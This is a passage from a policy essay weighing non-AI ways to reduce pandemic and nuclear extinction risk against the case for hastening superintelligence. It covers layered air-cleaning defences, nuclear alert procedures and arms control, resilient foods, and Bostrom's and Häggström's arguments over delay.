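Partial measures can be enough together. The reproduction number is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when it is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Suppose a virus has a reproduction number of 6, and that respirators, ventilation and far-ultraviolet light each cut transmission by 45%. If their effects are independent, each leaves 55% of the transmission that the others let through:

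6 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 1.0.

But the effects may not be independent. Ventilation and ultraviolet light clean the same air, so their removal rates add together. If each alone would lower the amount of live virus by 45%, together they would lower it by 62%, rather than the 70% expected if their effects were independent. The reproduction number would then be about 1.25.

Where infections happen matters even more. Suppose 30% of infections happen at home, where people use none of the three measures. Each measure still cuts total transmission by 45% if it prevents 64% of infections elsewhere. But even together, the measures prevent none of the infections at home, which alone keep the reproduction number at 1.8.

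| Measures in use | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| One | 3.3 |
| Two, independent | 1.8 |
| Three, independent | 1.0 |
| Three, two of which clean the same air | 1.25 |
| Three, none of which works at home | 2.0 |

People can also undo some of the benefit by taking more risks when they feel protected, or by refusing several measures at once. Occasionally, measures work better together than expected. If infection requires a minimum dose, two measures might keep people below it when neither would alone.

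Lowering the reproduction number can help even if it stays above the target of 1. In an outbreak with 100 new infections, where each round of infection lasts five days, a reproduction number of 1.25 would lead to about 8,700 new infections per round after 100 days. A reproduction number of 2 would lead to over 100 million if nobody became immune. Air cleaning and respirators could therefore slow an outbreak enough for a 100-day vaccine to arrive in time.

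### Costs and obstacles

Narrow AI can help most with designing vaccines and interpreting sequences. The main obstacles are elsewhere:

| Measure | Estimated cost | Main obstacle | Use of narrow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening in the EU | €1 for about €6 in avoided losses | Law | Recognizing dangerous sequences |
| Sequencing at US ports of entry | Under $1 billion a year | Money | Analysing samples |
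| Respirators for a seventh of the population | Under $300 a person | Manufacture and money | Little |
| Far-ultraviolet lamps | $10,000–20,000 a year per 100 square metres | Safety evidence, exposure limits and price | Little |
| Faster vaccines | £606 million a year in related UK research | Trials, manufacture and distribution | Design |

At 2022 prices, lamps would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per worker each year if ten people worked in each 100 square metres. Esvelt puts the economic losses from common infections at about $2,000 per US worker. The lamps would therefore have to prevent at least half of these losses to pay for themselves, which the nursing-home results make doubtful. LEDs could be much cheaper, but in 2022 their efficiency still had to improve about 50-fold.

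Governments already spend about as much on biosecurity as a respirator stockpile would cost, though mostly on other things. Britain's pandemic strategy of March 2026 has about £1 billion in funding, and its network of biosecurity centres has £1.83 billion, more than half of it for a single site at Weybridge. At Esvelt's figure of $300 per person, respirators for a seventh of the British population would cost up to about $3 billion. That is more than twice the funding for the pandemic strategy, but a stockpile would last for years. Equipping the same share of the American population would cost about $15 billion. Esvelt criticizes an American preparedness plan for allocating over two-thirds of its requested funding to medicine, when physical barriers could work sooner and against more kinds of virus.

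### Determined states and unknown agents

Screening cannot stop a government that wants a biological weapon, as Esvelt acknowledges. The Soviet Union built a large biological weapons programme even though diseases are hard to aim. Better methods of tracing an attack to its source would help deter states, as would a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The UK government reports provisional agreement on most proposals to strengthen it, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Respirators and clean air would protect people no matter who released the disease, and would make an attack less tempting because it would be more likely to fail. General AI would not obviously do better at restraining a determined government, and might give it new weapons.

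Unknown agents are a serious problem for screening but a smaller one for the other measures. AI tools may produce dangerous sequences that look unlike anything on a screening list. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one partial response, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a watermark in AI-designed proteins without impairing how they work. The watermark can identify only designs from tools that use it. Untargeted sequencing and air filters do not depend on recognizing the agent, though filters offer little protection against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects.

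Poor compliance would weaken respirators most, because they work only when people wear them. This is one reason to begin with essential workers, who are fewer and easier to train, and to combine respirators with ventilation and lamps, which need no cooperation from the people they protect. Sellers of DNA may also fail to comply, and voluntary schemes cannot compel them to.

Threats might also grow faster than defences. Esvelt cites research finding that a typical advance in biological techniques took 12 to 13 years to spread from leading laboratories to high-school students. Suppose a country needs five years to pass laws and build stockpiles. Its defences would be ready seven years early if a dangerous technique took 12 years to spread, but two years late if AI shortened that to three years. This is a realistic worry, since the US screening policy appeared 15 months after its deadline.

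It is a strong reason to buy defences now and restrict AI models that would help attackers, but a weak reason to race to general AI. General AI might also speed up trials and build factories, but the race could spread dangerous knowledge before the factories were running. A new virus does not make filters and respirators obsolete, which gives them an advantage over most software defences. The forecasting tournament's experts put the extinction risk from engineered pathogens at 1%. If filters, respirators and the other measures halved that risk, general AI could remove at most the remaining half a percentage point.

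## Reducing nuclear risk without general AI

For nuclear weapons to end humanity, a large-scale war would have to break out, smoke from its fires would have to cool the planet severely, and the famine that followed would have to kill everyone. Governments can lower the chance of each step separately, and most of the methods predate modern AI.

### Three factors

The yearly extinction risk from nuclear war is *w* · *c* · *e*, where *w* is the yearly chance of a large-scale nuclear war, *c* is the chance that such a war causes severe global cooling, and *e* is the chance that the cooling ends in extinction. If, for illustration, *w* = 1%, *c* = 10% and *e* = 1%, the risk is 0.001% a year, or about 0.1% a century. This happens to match Toby Ord's figure for nuclear existential risk, and it lies between the median estimates of the superforecasters and the experts in the forecasting tournament.

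Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the total risk. Halving all three cuts it to an eighth, or about 0.0125% a century, so no single measure has to work very well.

The 0.1% figure assumes that humanity could fight another war after surviving the first. A 1% yearly chance of war adds up to a 63% chance of at least one war in a century, so if the first war used up the arsenals, the total would be about 0.06%. The factors can also affect each other. If smaller arsenals halved the chance of severe cooling but made leaders twice as likely to fight, the risk of extinction would stay the same. Measures that reduce this risk equally can still differ greatly in how many lives they save, because preventing a war spares everyone whom the blasts and the famine would have killed.

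### False alarms and the time to decide

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take less than 15. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to locate and could be destroyed before launch. Both countries therefore keep the option of launching on warning, or firing while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. Once officers have detected an attack and briefed the president, he may have ten minutes or less to decide.

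On November 9, 1979, computers at the US air defence headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Crews prepared for war, fighter planes took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Somebody had fed data from a test scenario into the live warning system. A 1980 report to the US Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater describes the episode. The Air Force then built a separate site for running tests to prevent a repeat. Seven months after the first alarm, a faulty computer chip caused another false one.

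The officers in 1979 had time to compare the computers with the sensors, and most proposals for safer launch procedures are meant to give officers more time. A government could decide never to launch on warning alone and rely on submarines, which are very hard to find, for retaliation. It could also take its silo missiles off alert by removing a part that takes hours to replace. President George H. W. Bush did something similar in 1991, when he took bombers and 450 older missiles off alert without waiting for a treaty.

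Critics of taking missiles off alert worry that in a crisis each side would rush to make its missiles ready again, and that the side that finished first might be tempted to strike. This is a reasonable objection to removing parts from missiles, but it does not apply to a decision to wait until after the first explosions before retaliating. A president can wait while keeping missiles ready to fire, provided enough of the submarines would survive.

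Nuclear weapons can still be launched about as quickly as during the Cold War. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, the Federation of American Scientists' running count, that about 2,100 American, Russian, British and French warheads are on high alert.

Nuclear risk also depends on who can order a launch. The US president can do so alone. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues) reports that Putin's order is believed to need a second signature from the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. A second signature protects against one person's bad judgement, though less so if that person appoints the other signatory.

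Outside reviews are meant to find weaknesses like the one that caused the 1979 alarm before they do any harm. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, led a review of American safeguards in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in a defence law passed in 2021. Such reviews are cheap and need no agreement with a rival, so a country can carry them out even when relations are terrible.

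Hotlines also help by letting leaders explain what they are doing. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct link the next year. They used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to explain the movements of their fleets. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

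These measures mainly reduce the chance of an accidental war. Suppose a convincing false alarm reached a leader once every 20 years, and the leader had a 2% chance of launching in response. False alarms would then add 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of nuclear war. If the total chance were 1% a year, eliminating false alarms would lower it only to 0.9%. Halving the total would also require fewer crises and less escalation.

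### Fewer warheads

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026. Of the 2026 total, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | In military stockpile | Total, including retired |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
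| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

The best evidence that direct measures can work is that bitter rivals destroyed tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and they sometimes moved quickly. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made similar promises eight days later, and neither leader waited for a treaty or inspections.

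The reduction in nuclear warheads is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kristensen and colleagues point out that officials like to credit recent agreements, but most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, just after the Cold War ended and the Soviet Union collapsed. Governments can't reproduce those conditions at will. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they had already retired. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* predicts that new warheads will soon be added faster than old ones are dismantled. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

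An 83% cut in warheads also doesn't imply an equal cut in the chance of severe cooling. In Xia and co-authors' famine study, a simulated India–Pakistan war with only 250 warheads of 100 kilotons each killed 2 billion people, though most of those countries' actual weapons are thought to be smaller. If a few hundred warheads on cities can do that much damage, going from 12,000 to 6,000 may change the outcome very little. Cuts from today's levels would have to be deep to halve *c*, unless planners also changed the remaining weapons' targets.

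### Different targets

A warhead that hits a missile silo on open farmland produces deadly fallout but much less smoke than one that hits a city or a refinery. Planners could therefore lower the chance of severe cooling from smoke by removing urban and industrial targets, without giving up any weapons.

Aiming at silos gives the other side more reason to launch on warning, so a plan that reduces *c* might raise *w*. Planners could avoid both problems by choosing military targets that are neither near cities nor part of the enemy's nuclear forces, such as remote bases. But many military targets are close to towns. Also, no inspector can check where a missile is aimed, so a rival would have little reason to believe that a country had changed its plans.

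The United States is now reviewing its nuclear plans for other reasons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes revisions that would add options for limited nuclear strikes. According to news reports, they would also give less weight to "damage limitation", the ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces before they can be used. This requirement has historically driven arms races, because the United States needs more warheads to target each new enemy missile. Dropping it could make a smaller arsenal acceptable and give Russia and China less cause to fear a first strike. However, the options for limited strikes may make leaders more willing to start a nuclear war. Such a war would burn fewer cities if it stayed limited, but nobody knows whether it would.

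### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It capped each country at 1,550 strategic warheads deployed on 700 long-range missiles and bombers (Cyprus Mail, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START*, 2026). Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but he let the treaty lapse without formally replying and called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). His administration wants a treaty that also covers Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. Russia has promised to stay within the old limits for as long as the United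 States does.

Some American analysts think Trump was right. Putin's offer included no verification, and Schneider (2026) argues in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* that Russia would have cheated at little risk while the United States kept its word. He quotes a congressional commission's finding that Russia had violated or failed to comply with nearly every major arms control agreement over 20 years.

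That record is a strong argument for inspections, but an unverified limit may still have value. The US State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia did not go far above the limits in 2024, although it may have exceeded them slightly at times. Large violations are hard to hide because most take a long time. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days but would need months to add warheads to all its submarines and several years to do the same for its land-based missiles. They also warn that outside estimates will become less reliable the longer the two countries go without exchanging data.

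Estimates differ on how far the arsenals could grow. Knox (2026) writes in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the two countries could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Kristensen and colleagues repeat a 2023 estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60%, but they now count only about 810 strategic warheads in Russian storage, enough for an increase of about 45%. Neither country is known to have begun a large build-up.

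Negotiations have hardly started. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On November 19, at their summit in Shenzhen, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

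China gave one small sign that it might soften its position on arms limits. It has long refused to discuss them until the two larger powers make deep cuts, but Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat this condition in his statement for the summit. Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to China's build-up. If his account is accurate, this would be a large concession, since 2,000 weapons is more than half of the American stockpile.

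### Feeding people without much sunlight

If a war darkened the sky for years, survival would depend on food. The world's grain reserves are very roughly 900 million tonnes. A person can live on about 0.6 kilograms of grain a day, so the reserves could feed everyone for around six months if none of it went to animals. If failing farms still supplied a fifth of what people needed, the reserves would last about seven and a half months.

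Larger food reserves would help but are expensive. Another year's supply for the whole world would cost about $450 billion at $250 a tonne, and five years' worth would cost over $2 trillion. Buying it quickly would also raise food prices for people who are already hungry.

In their 2014 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*, the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce looked for a cheaper answer in foods that need little or no sunlight, including mushrooms grown on dead trees, protein pressed from leaves, sugar made from plant fibre, and bacteria that feed on natural gas. They concluded that the world could feed everyone for five years, given planning and cooperation between countries.

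Later work gives more exact figures for foods that use the remaining light. Alvarado and colleagues, including Denkenberger and Pearce, calculated in 2020 how fast simple greenhouses of timber and plastic film could be built in the tropics. In their model, the greenhouses provide 36% of everyone's food by the end of the first year and all of it after 30 months. The supply of plastic film limits how fast they can be built. The food costs about $2.30 more per dry kilogram, which adds over a dollar a day to the cost of feeding one person. Hundreds of millions of people couldn't pay that without help.

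Seaweed may provide food faster. *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Source After a Nuclear War* (Jehn et al., 2024) simulated seaweed growth in the cooled oceans and found that tropical farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food needs within 9 to 14 months. Growth improves after a larger war because colder surface water mixes with deeper water and brings up nutrients. Seaweed contains so much iodine that people could eat only part of the harvest directly, and the rest would have to become animal feed or fuel.

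These foods would arrive just as the reserves were running out, or somewhat later. To fill the gap, countries would have to ration food, slaughter most livestock early and eat the grain the animals would have consumed. Denmark avoided a famine this way in 1917, when a wartime blockade cut off its imports, though on a small scale and with a working government and normal sunshine. It killed most of its pigs and gave their feed to people.

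Preparing is cheap compared with storing food. Denkenberger and Pearce estimated in 2016 that planning, research and development for such foods would cost at most $400 for each expected life saved. They assumed a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that cut harvests by a tenth and killed about 500 million people if nobody had prepared. Those inputs are rough guesses by people who campaign for the idea. Even at ten times the cost, preparing would still compare well with much of what rich countries spend on safety. A bigger doubt is whether anyone could build farms and greenhouses on this scale after a war had wrecked shipping, finance and trade, since no country has tried a full-scale pilot.

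### Islands as refuges

Causing human extinction would take much more than causing famine, and people in some places would probably survive even if the rest of the world did not prepare. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, 2022) compared 38 island countries and found Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu the most resilient. Australia and New Zealand together have over 30 million people and normally export a large share of their food. The ocean around them would soften the cooling.

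New Zealand, which Boyd and Wilson studied in detail, could still collapse. It imports most of its fuel and many essential machine parts, so its farms might stop working even if pasture kept growing. The remedies are ordinary, such as stocking spare parts, making tractor fuel locally and planning how to distribute food. A government could start on these now without the agreement of any nuclear power.

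It is hard to know how much resilient foods and refuges would lower *e*. They might save billions of people from starvation while barely changing the chance of extinction, which depends on what happens to the last few thousand survivors. The estimate that they would halve *e* from 1% to 0.5% is a guess. But the same preparations would also help after a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid strike, which arms control can't prevent.

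### Why direct measures stall

These measures require no new scientific discoveries, so humanity could reduce nuclear risk now, without general AI. Politics has kept leaders from adopting more of them, which is why so little is happening.

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three large nuclear powers. Two rivals can agree on equal numbers of weapons, but with three, the United States may want enough to deter Russia and China together, which neither of them would accept. Talks also break down easily over other disputes. The United States broke off its nuclear dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and China let talks with the United States lapse after a single meeting in November 2023, in protest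 at American arms sales to Taiwan.

A treaty needs two or three willing governments and often a vote in the US Senate, but one government can decide on its own to wait before launching, review its safeguards or prepare a food plan. The measures that require the least trust should therefore come first. Most of them reduce the chance of accidental war, or of extinction after a war, rather than the size of the arsenals.

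### Whether general AI would do better

With the illustrative values, even an AI that prevented all nuclear war would reduce extinction risk by only 0.1 percentage points per century, or by 0.0125 points if governments had already halved all three factors.

The best argument that AI could reduce nuclear risk is that it could help verify arms control treaties. Analysts already estimate the size of arsenals from satellite pictures, official documents and news reports, and an AI system could search far more of this material for new silos or unusual activity at a submarine base. Better evidence would make cheating riskier and might persuade a suspicious government to sign a treaty. But narrow AI is suited to this work, because image analysis is a well-defined task. Counting warheads in storage is harder because inspectors need permission to enter the building, and a more intelligent AI would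 not remove that need.

AI might also help with negotiation and crisis diplomacy, as Forethought and Bostrom hope, but the 2026 talks have not failed for lack of clever proposals. Putin made a simple one-year offer that Trump's government didn't want.

AI could also make nuclear war more likely. A country feels safe waiting to see whether a warning of attack is real only if it has a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate. Suppose it has eight submarines at sea, and an enemy has an independent 10% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all eight is then one in 100 million. If using AI to analyze ocean sensor data raised the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of finding all eight would be 43%. A government that feared this would have reason to build more weapons, put them on higher alert or fire them sooner.

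AI could give leaders more or less time to decide. If it spotted false alarms quickly, they would have more of their ten minutes to think. But they would have less time if rivals used AI to plan and carry out attacks faster, and they would use it worse if officers trusted an AI warning too much to check the sensors, as their predecessors did in 1979. SIPRI reports growing uncertainty about how far states are already building AI into nuclear command and communication systems.

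The simplest safeguard is a rule that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese governments have endorsed the idea, but Perry World House notes that governments have made no formal commitment against AI launch decisions. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) reported a week before the Shenzhen summit that the three largest nuclear powers were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their arsenals, but their joint statement did not include one.

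Perry World House still sees an opening, because concern about AI has produced some cooperation while ordinary arms control has stalled, and because armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement made now to stay useful for years. If this is right, AI's main near-term contribution to nuclear safety may be to give rivals something new to talk about, which requires no advance in the technology.

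A race to general AI would put that cooperation at risk. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive military advantage might consider attacking first. If such fears doubled the yearly chance of large-scale nuclear war from 1% to 2% for ten years, the chance of such a war during that decade would rise from about 10% to 18%. This would add about 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk, nearly as much as would remain over a century if all three factors were halved.

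## What the intermediate options give up

Respirators, hotlines and arms control don't slow AI down, so a government can adopt them without giving up anything advanced AI might provide. The case for speed is strongest against pauses, limits on computing power and rules that allow only narrow AI, because these slow AI development. Some of the people who will die during any delay might have been saved by superintelligence, and humanity may face dangers that only superintelligence can handle.

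### Lives lost while waiting

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. If superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, the most generous assumption about its medicine, each year of delay would allow 62 million deaths, whereas extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. Counting only deaths among people now alive, a one-year delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it allowed if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points.

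The figure is lower when AI is more dangerous, because people who die during the delay lose only a chance of surviving the launch. If a share *d* of people die during the delay, and launching today carries a risk *a*, the delay must lower that risk by

*d*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *d*).

To save as many lives as it loses, a one-year delay must lower AI risk by 0.61 percentage points if the risk is 20%, and by 0.38 points if it is 50%. Safety research that removed a tenth of a 20% risk in a year would lower it by two points, over three times what is needed. If the risk had already fallen to 5%, the same rate of progress would remove only half a point, and waiting another year would lose more lives than it saved.

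The table shows how, when AI risk is low, the break-even point changes with what AI brings. The last three rows count quality-adjusted years of life and assume people would otherwise live 40 more years on average.

| What AI brings on arrival | Reduction in AI risk that offsets a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| An end to all death | 0.76 points |
| An end to half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| 20 more years of life for each person | 0.25 points |
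| No extra years, but life 10% better | 0.23 points |
| No extra years, but life twice as good | 1.25 points |

If AI medicine added only 20 years to each life, someone who died during the delay would miss those 20 years, while extinction would take an average of 60 years from everyone. Counting years instead of lives changes little if AI would give everyone another 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, because old and young would then lose almost the same amount by dying too soon. Better living conditions can matter more than medicine, since a delay withholds them from everyone. But an AI that immediately doubled everyone's quality of life would be even more remarkable than one that added 20 years.

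Bostrom's timing models give a much higher estimate of the deaths from a short delay, because they assign everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. That rate would mean about 205 million deaths a year worldwide, more than three times the actual number. Most people's risk of death stays low for decades and then climbs steeply, so a short delay would lead to fewer deaths than the models imply, and a very long one would lead to more. With the actual death rate, an initial AI risk of 20% that fell by 10% a year would justify waiting about ten years, compared with eight months in his simplest timing model.

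### Dangers nobody has thought of yet

Vaccines and arms control protect people from dangers they already know about. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, so that any student could have destroyed a city.

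Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world has no dependable way to solve global problems, and at least a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so would greatly harm them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so the hypothesis could be true even if the risk of extinction were low.

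Differential technology development would buy time, but it would not be enough if attackers kept their advantage permanently. Bostrom's general remedies are much more effective policing and much stronger global governance. As an example of what such policing might involve, he describes a society in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck while AI watches for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. Many people would prefer an aligned superintelligence that could protect them more gently, and this hope is probably the best reason to think that narrow defences will not be enough.

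It is a weaker reason to hurry, because superintelligence might itself be a black ball, and AI that sped up research in every field would bring any other black balls sooner too. Bostrom also describes a case much like an AI race. Suppose Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would build the bomb first. Bostrom treats this as a vulnerability in its own right, because competition pushes people into a gamble they would rather nobody took.

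### Whether the danger is temporary

Aschenbrenner's case for faster growth is based on the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", and that if people survive it, the risk of extinction could fall to a low level and stay there. Toby Ord believes this, as the astronomer Carl Sagan did before him. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that the hypothesis is poorly supported and that a great deal depends on it.

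Thorstad starts with a model in which each century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries, and if it is 0.1%, nearly 1,000. Cutting this century's risk by some fraction is worth that fraction of a century, so even removing it completely is worth only one more century, because the danger returns in the next. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth even less, about five-ninths of a century. Surviving this century opens up a very long future only if later centuries are much safer.

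The same reasoning applies to AI's protective benefit. Supporters expect AI to end the dangerous period, but it would be worth far less than they hope if equally serious dangers replaced the ones it dealt with. One reader of *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that a successful launch would differ from other draws from the urn because it promises lasting safety with no further draws. If that is right, humanity has a strong reason to build superintelligence eventually. But the same reader favours working towards a global pause of several decades, because they think extinction from other causes is very unlikely in the meantime.

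The yearly risks support this patience. On Ord's figures, the dangers other than AI total about 7% over a century, or 0.08 percentage points a year. Even a risk of 20% per century would add only about 0.2 points a year. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival should therefore accept a one-year delay that lowered AI risk by a quarter of a point. That is about a third of the reduction needed to offset the deaths of individuals during that year, if AI would end all death.

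Haste would make sense if a black ball were likely within a few years and only superintelligence could deal with it. Nobody can show this for an invention that hasn't been thought of yet. The argument is easier to make for engineered pathogens, which people can foresee, but filters and DNA screening already offer some protection against those.

### The argument from astronomical waste

If we count future generations, delay seems at first to do far more harm. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If ten billion people could live around each of its ten trillion stars, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives a second.

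Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians who want as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years. Lowering the risk of losing that future by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

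That figure assumes that a civilization that survived would stay safe for an extremely long time. If it faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, a one-point reduction would be worth only about five years of human existence in Thorstad's model. But in that case superintelligence would not have ended the danger, and future generations would gain much less from getting superintelligence early.

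Bostrom's 2026 paper is consistent with his 2003 one, which already said that someone concerned mainly with existing people has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a global catastrophe, and should therefore care more about speed. The new paper works out that side of the argument in detail. Bostrom wrote that the analysis he had left for later "might never get done".

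The choice of who counts changes the break-even point for a one-year delay from 0.76 percentage points to almost nothing, a far larger effect than that of any assumption about medicine.

### The old, the ill and the poor

Even among people now alive, interests differ. Bostrom points out that the old and the ill may not live to see a later, safer launch, while people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from an earlier, riskier one. He argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore favour an earlier launch. He also finds that people in poor countries have less time to wait on average, because their younger populations do not fully make up for their shorter lives.

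Bostrom rejects the idea that someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life. If that were true, the case for waiting would be stronger, since the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch. He argues that poor health is much of what makes extra years unattractive in old age, and that AI might cure it. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining time. It also suggests that many would hesitate to risk that time on a dangerous launch, although superintelligence might offer them many more years as well as better health.

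The old and ill would benefit from a faster launch only if treatments reached them quickly. Suppose that clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution took ten years after a successful launch. A one-year delay would still lead to about 62 million more deaths, because treatments would arrive a year later. But the roughly 620 million people who will die in the first ten years would gain no extra life from an immediate launch, and they would still face its risk. Many of them are the people speed is supposed to help most. Faster trials and wider access to medicine, which don't require superintelligence, would help them more.

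People also care about one another. A grandmother might accept a delay for the sake of her grandchildren, and a young man might want to hurry for the sake of his parents. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. Such concerns matter less if the decision falls to a few people who mainly want to save themselves. Binder, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warns that such people should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole, and that spreading AI safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. For example, a technique that lowered AI risk from 50% to 20% might persuade them to launch when they would otherwise have waited.

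### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's replies

Häggström finds it hard to accept Bostrom's decision to publish the calculation for existing people first. He argues that this order lets Bostrom make a case for rushing ahead and then, if challenged, disown the policy as merely the result of one moral perspective. In Häggström's view, Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to study now and what he postpones to a future that might never come.

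Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. If an ordinary person were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, he expects they would be bewildered rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He calls it paternalism to argue that people are confused about their own interests, and he does not want anyone to impose a 95% chance of death on people for their own good.

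Readers raised similar objections when Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong. He replied that he would not argue for the focus on existing people as correct, or endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one possible part of a more complicated view, like one party in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He agreed that people might quote the paper misleadingly. He also agreed that people may not want the world to end, but said this belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

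One reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments in practice care far more about their present citizens than about people who might live in future millennia. He is probably right about how governments spend money, but people can care less about distant generations and still care whether there are any. Public opinion is less clear than either side suggests. Another reader cited survey research by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest way.

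### Who has agreed to the risk

Häggström accepts that the collective consent he asks for falls short of the standard for medical consent, because people who were outvoted could not opt out. He would seek this consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in 2025 that neither condition had been met.

One of Bostrom's readers complained that his surgery analogy leaves the decision to a planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that studying the risks of an operation can help a patient decide, and that a similar analysis of AI can be useful whoever ought to make the decision. He expects the actual decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the practical question is how different people might want to nudge that process.

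This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not entitle anyone to act on the result. The people who would die during a delay have not agreed to it either, so the demand for consent applies to both choices. The choices are still not equivalent, because launching a dangerous system would expose everyone to a new threat, whereas waiting would leave people with illnesses they already have. The poll that accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence covered only the US, but it does not support the idea that the public has accepted the risk.

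### Delay and permanent abstention

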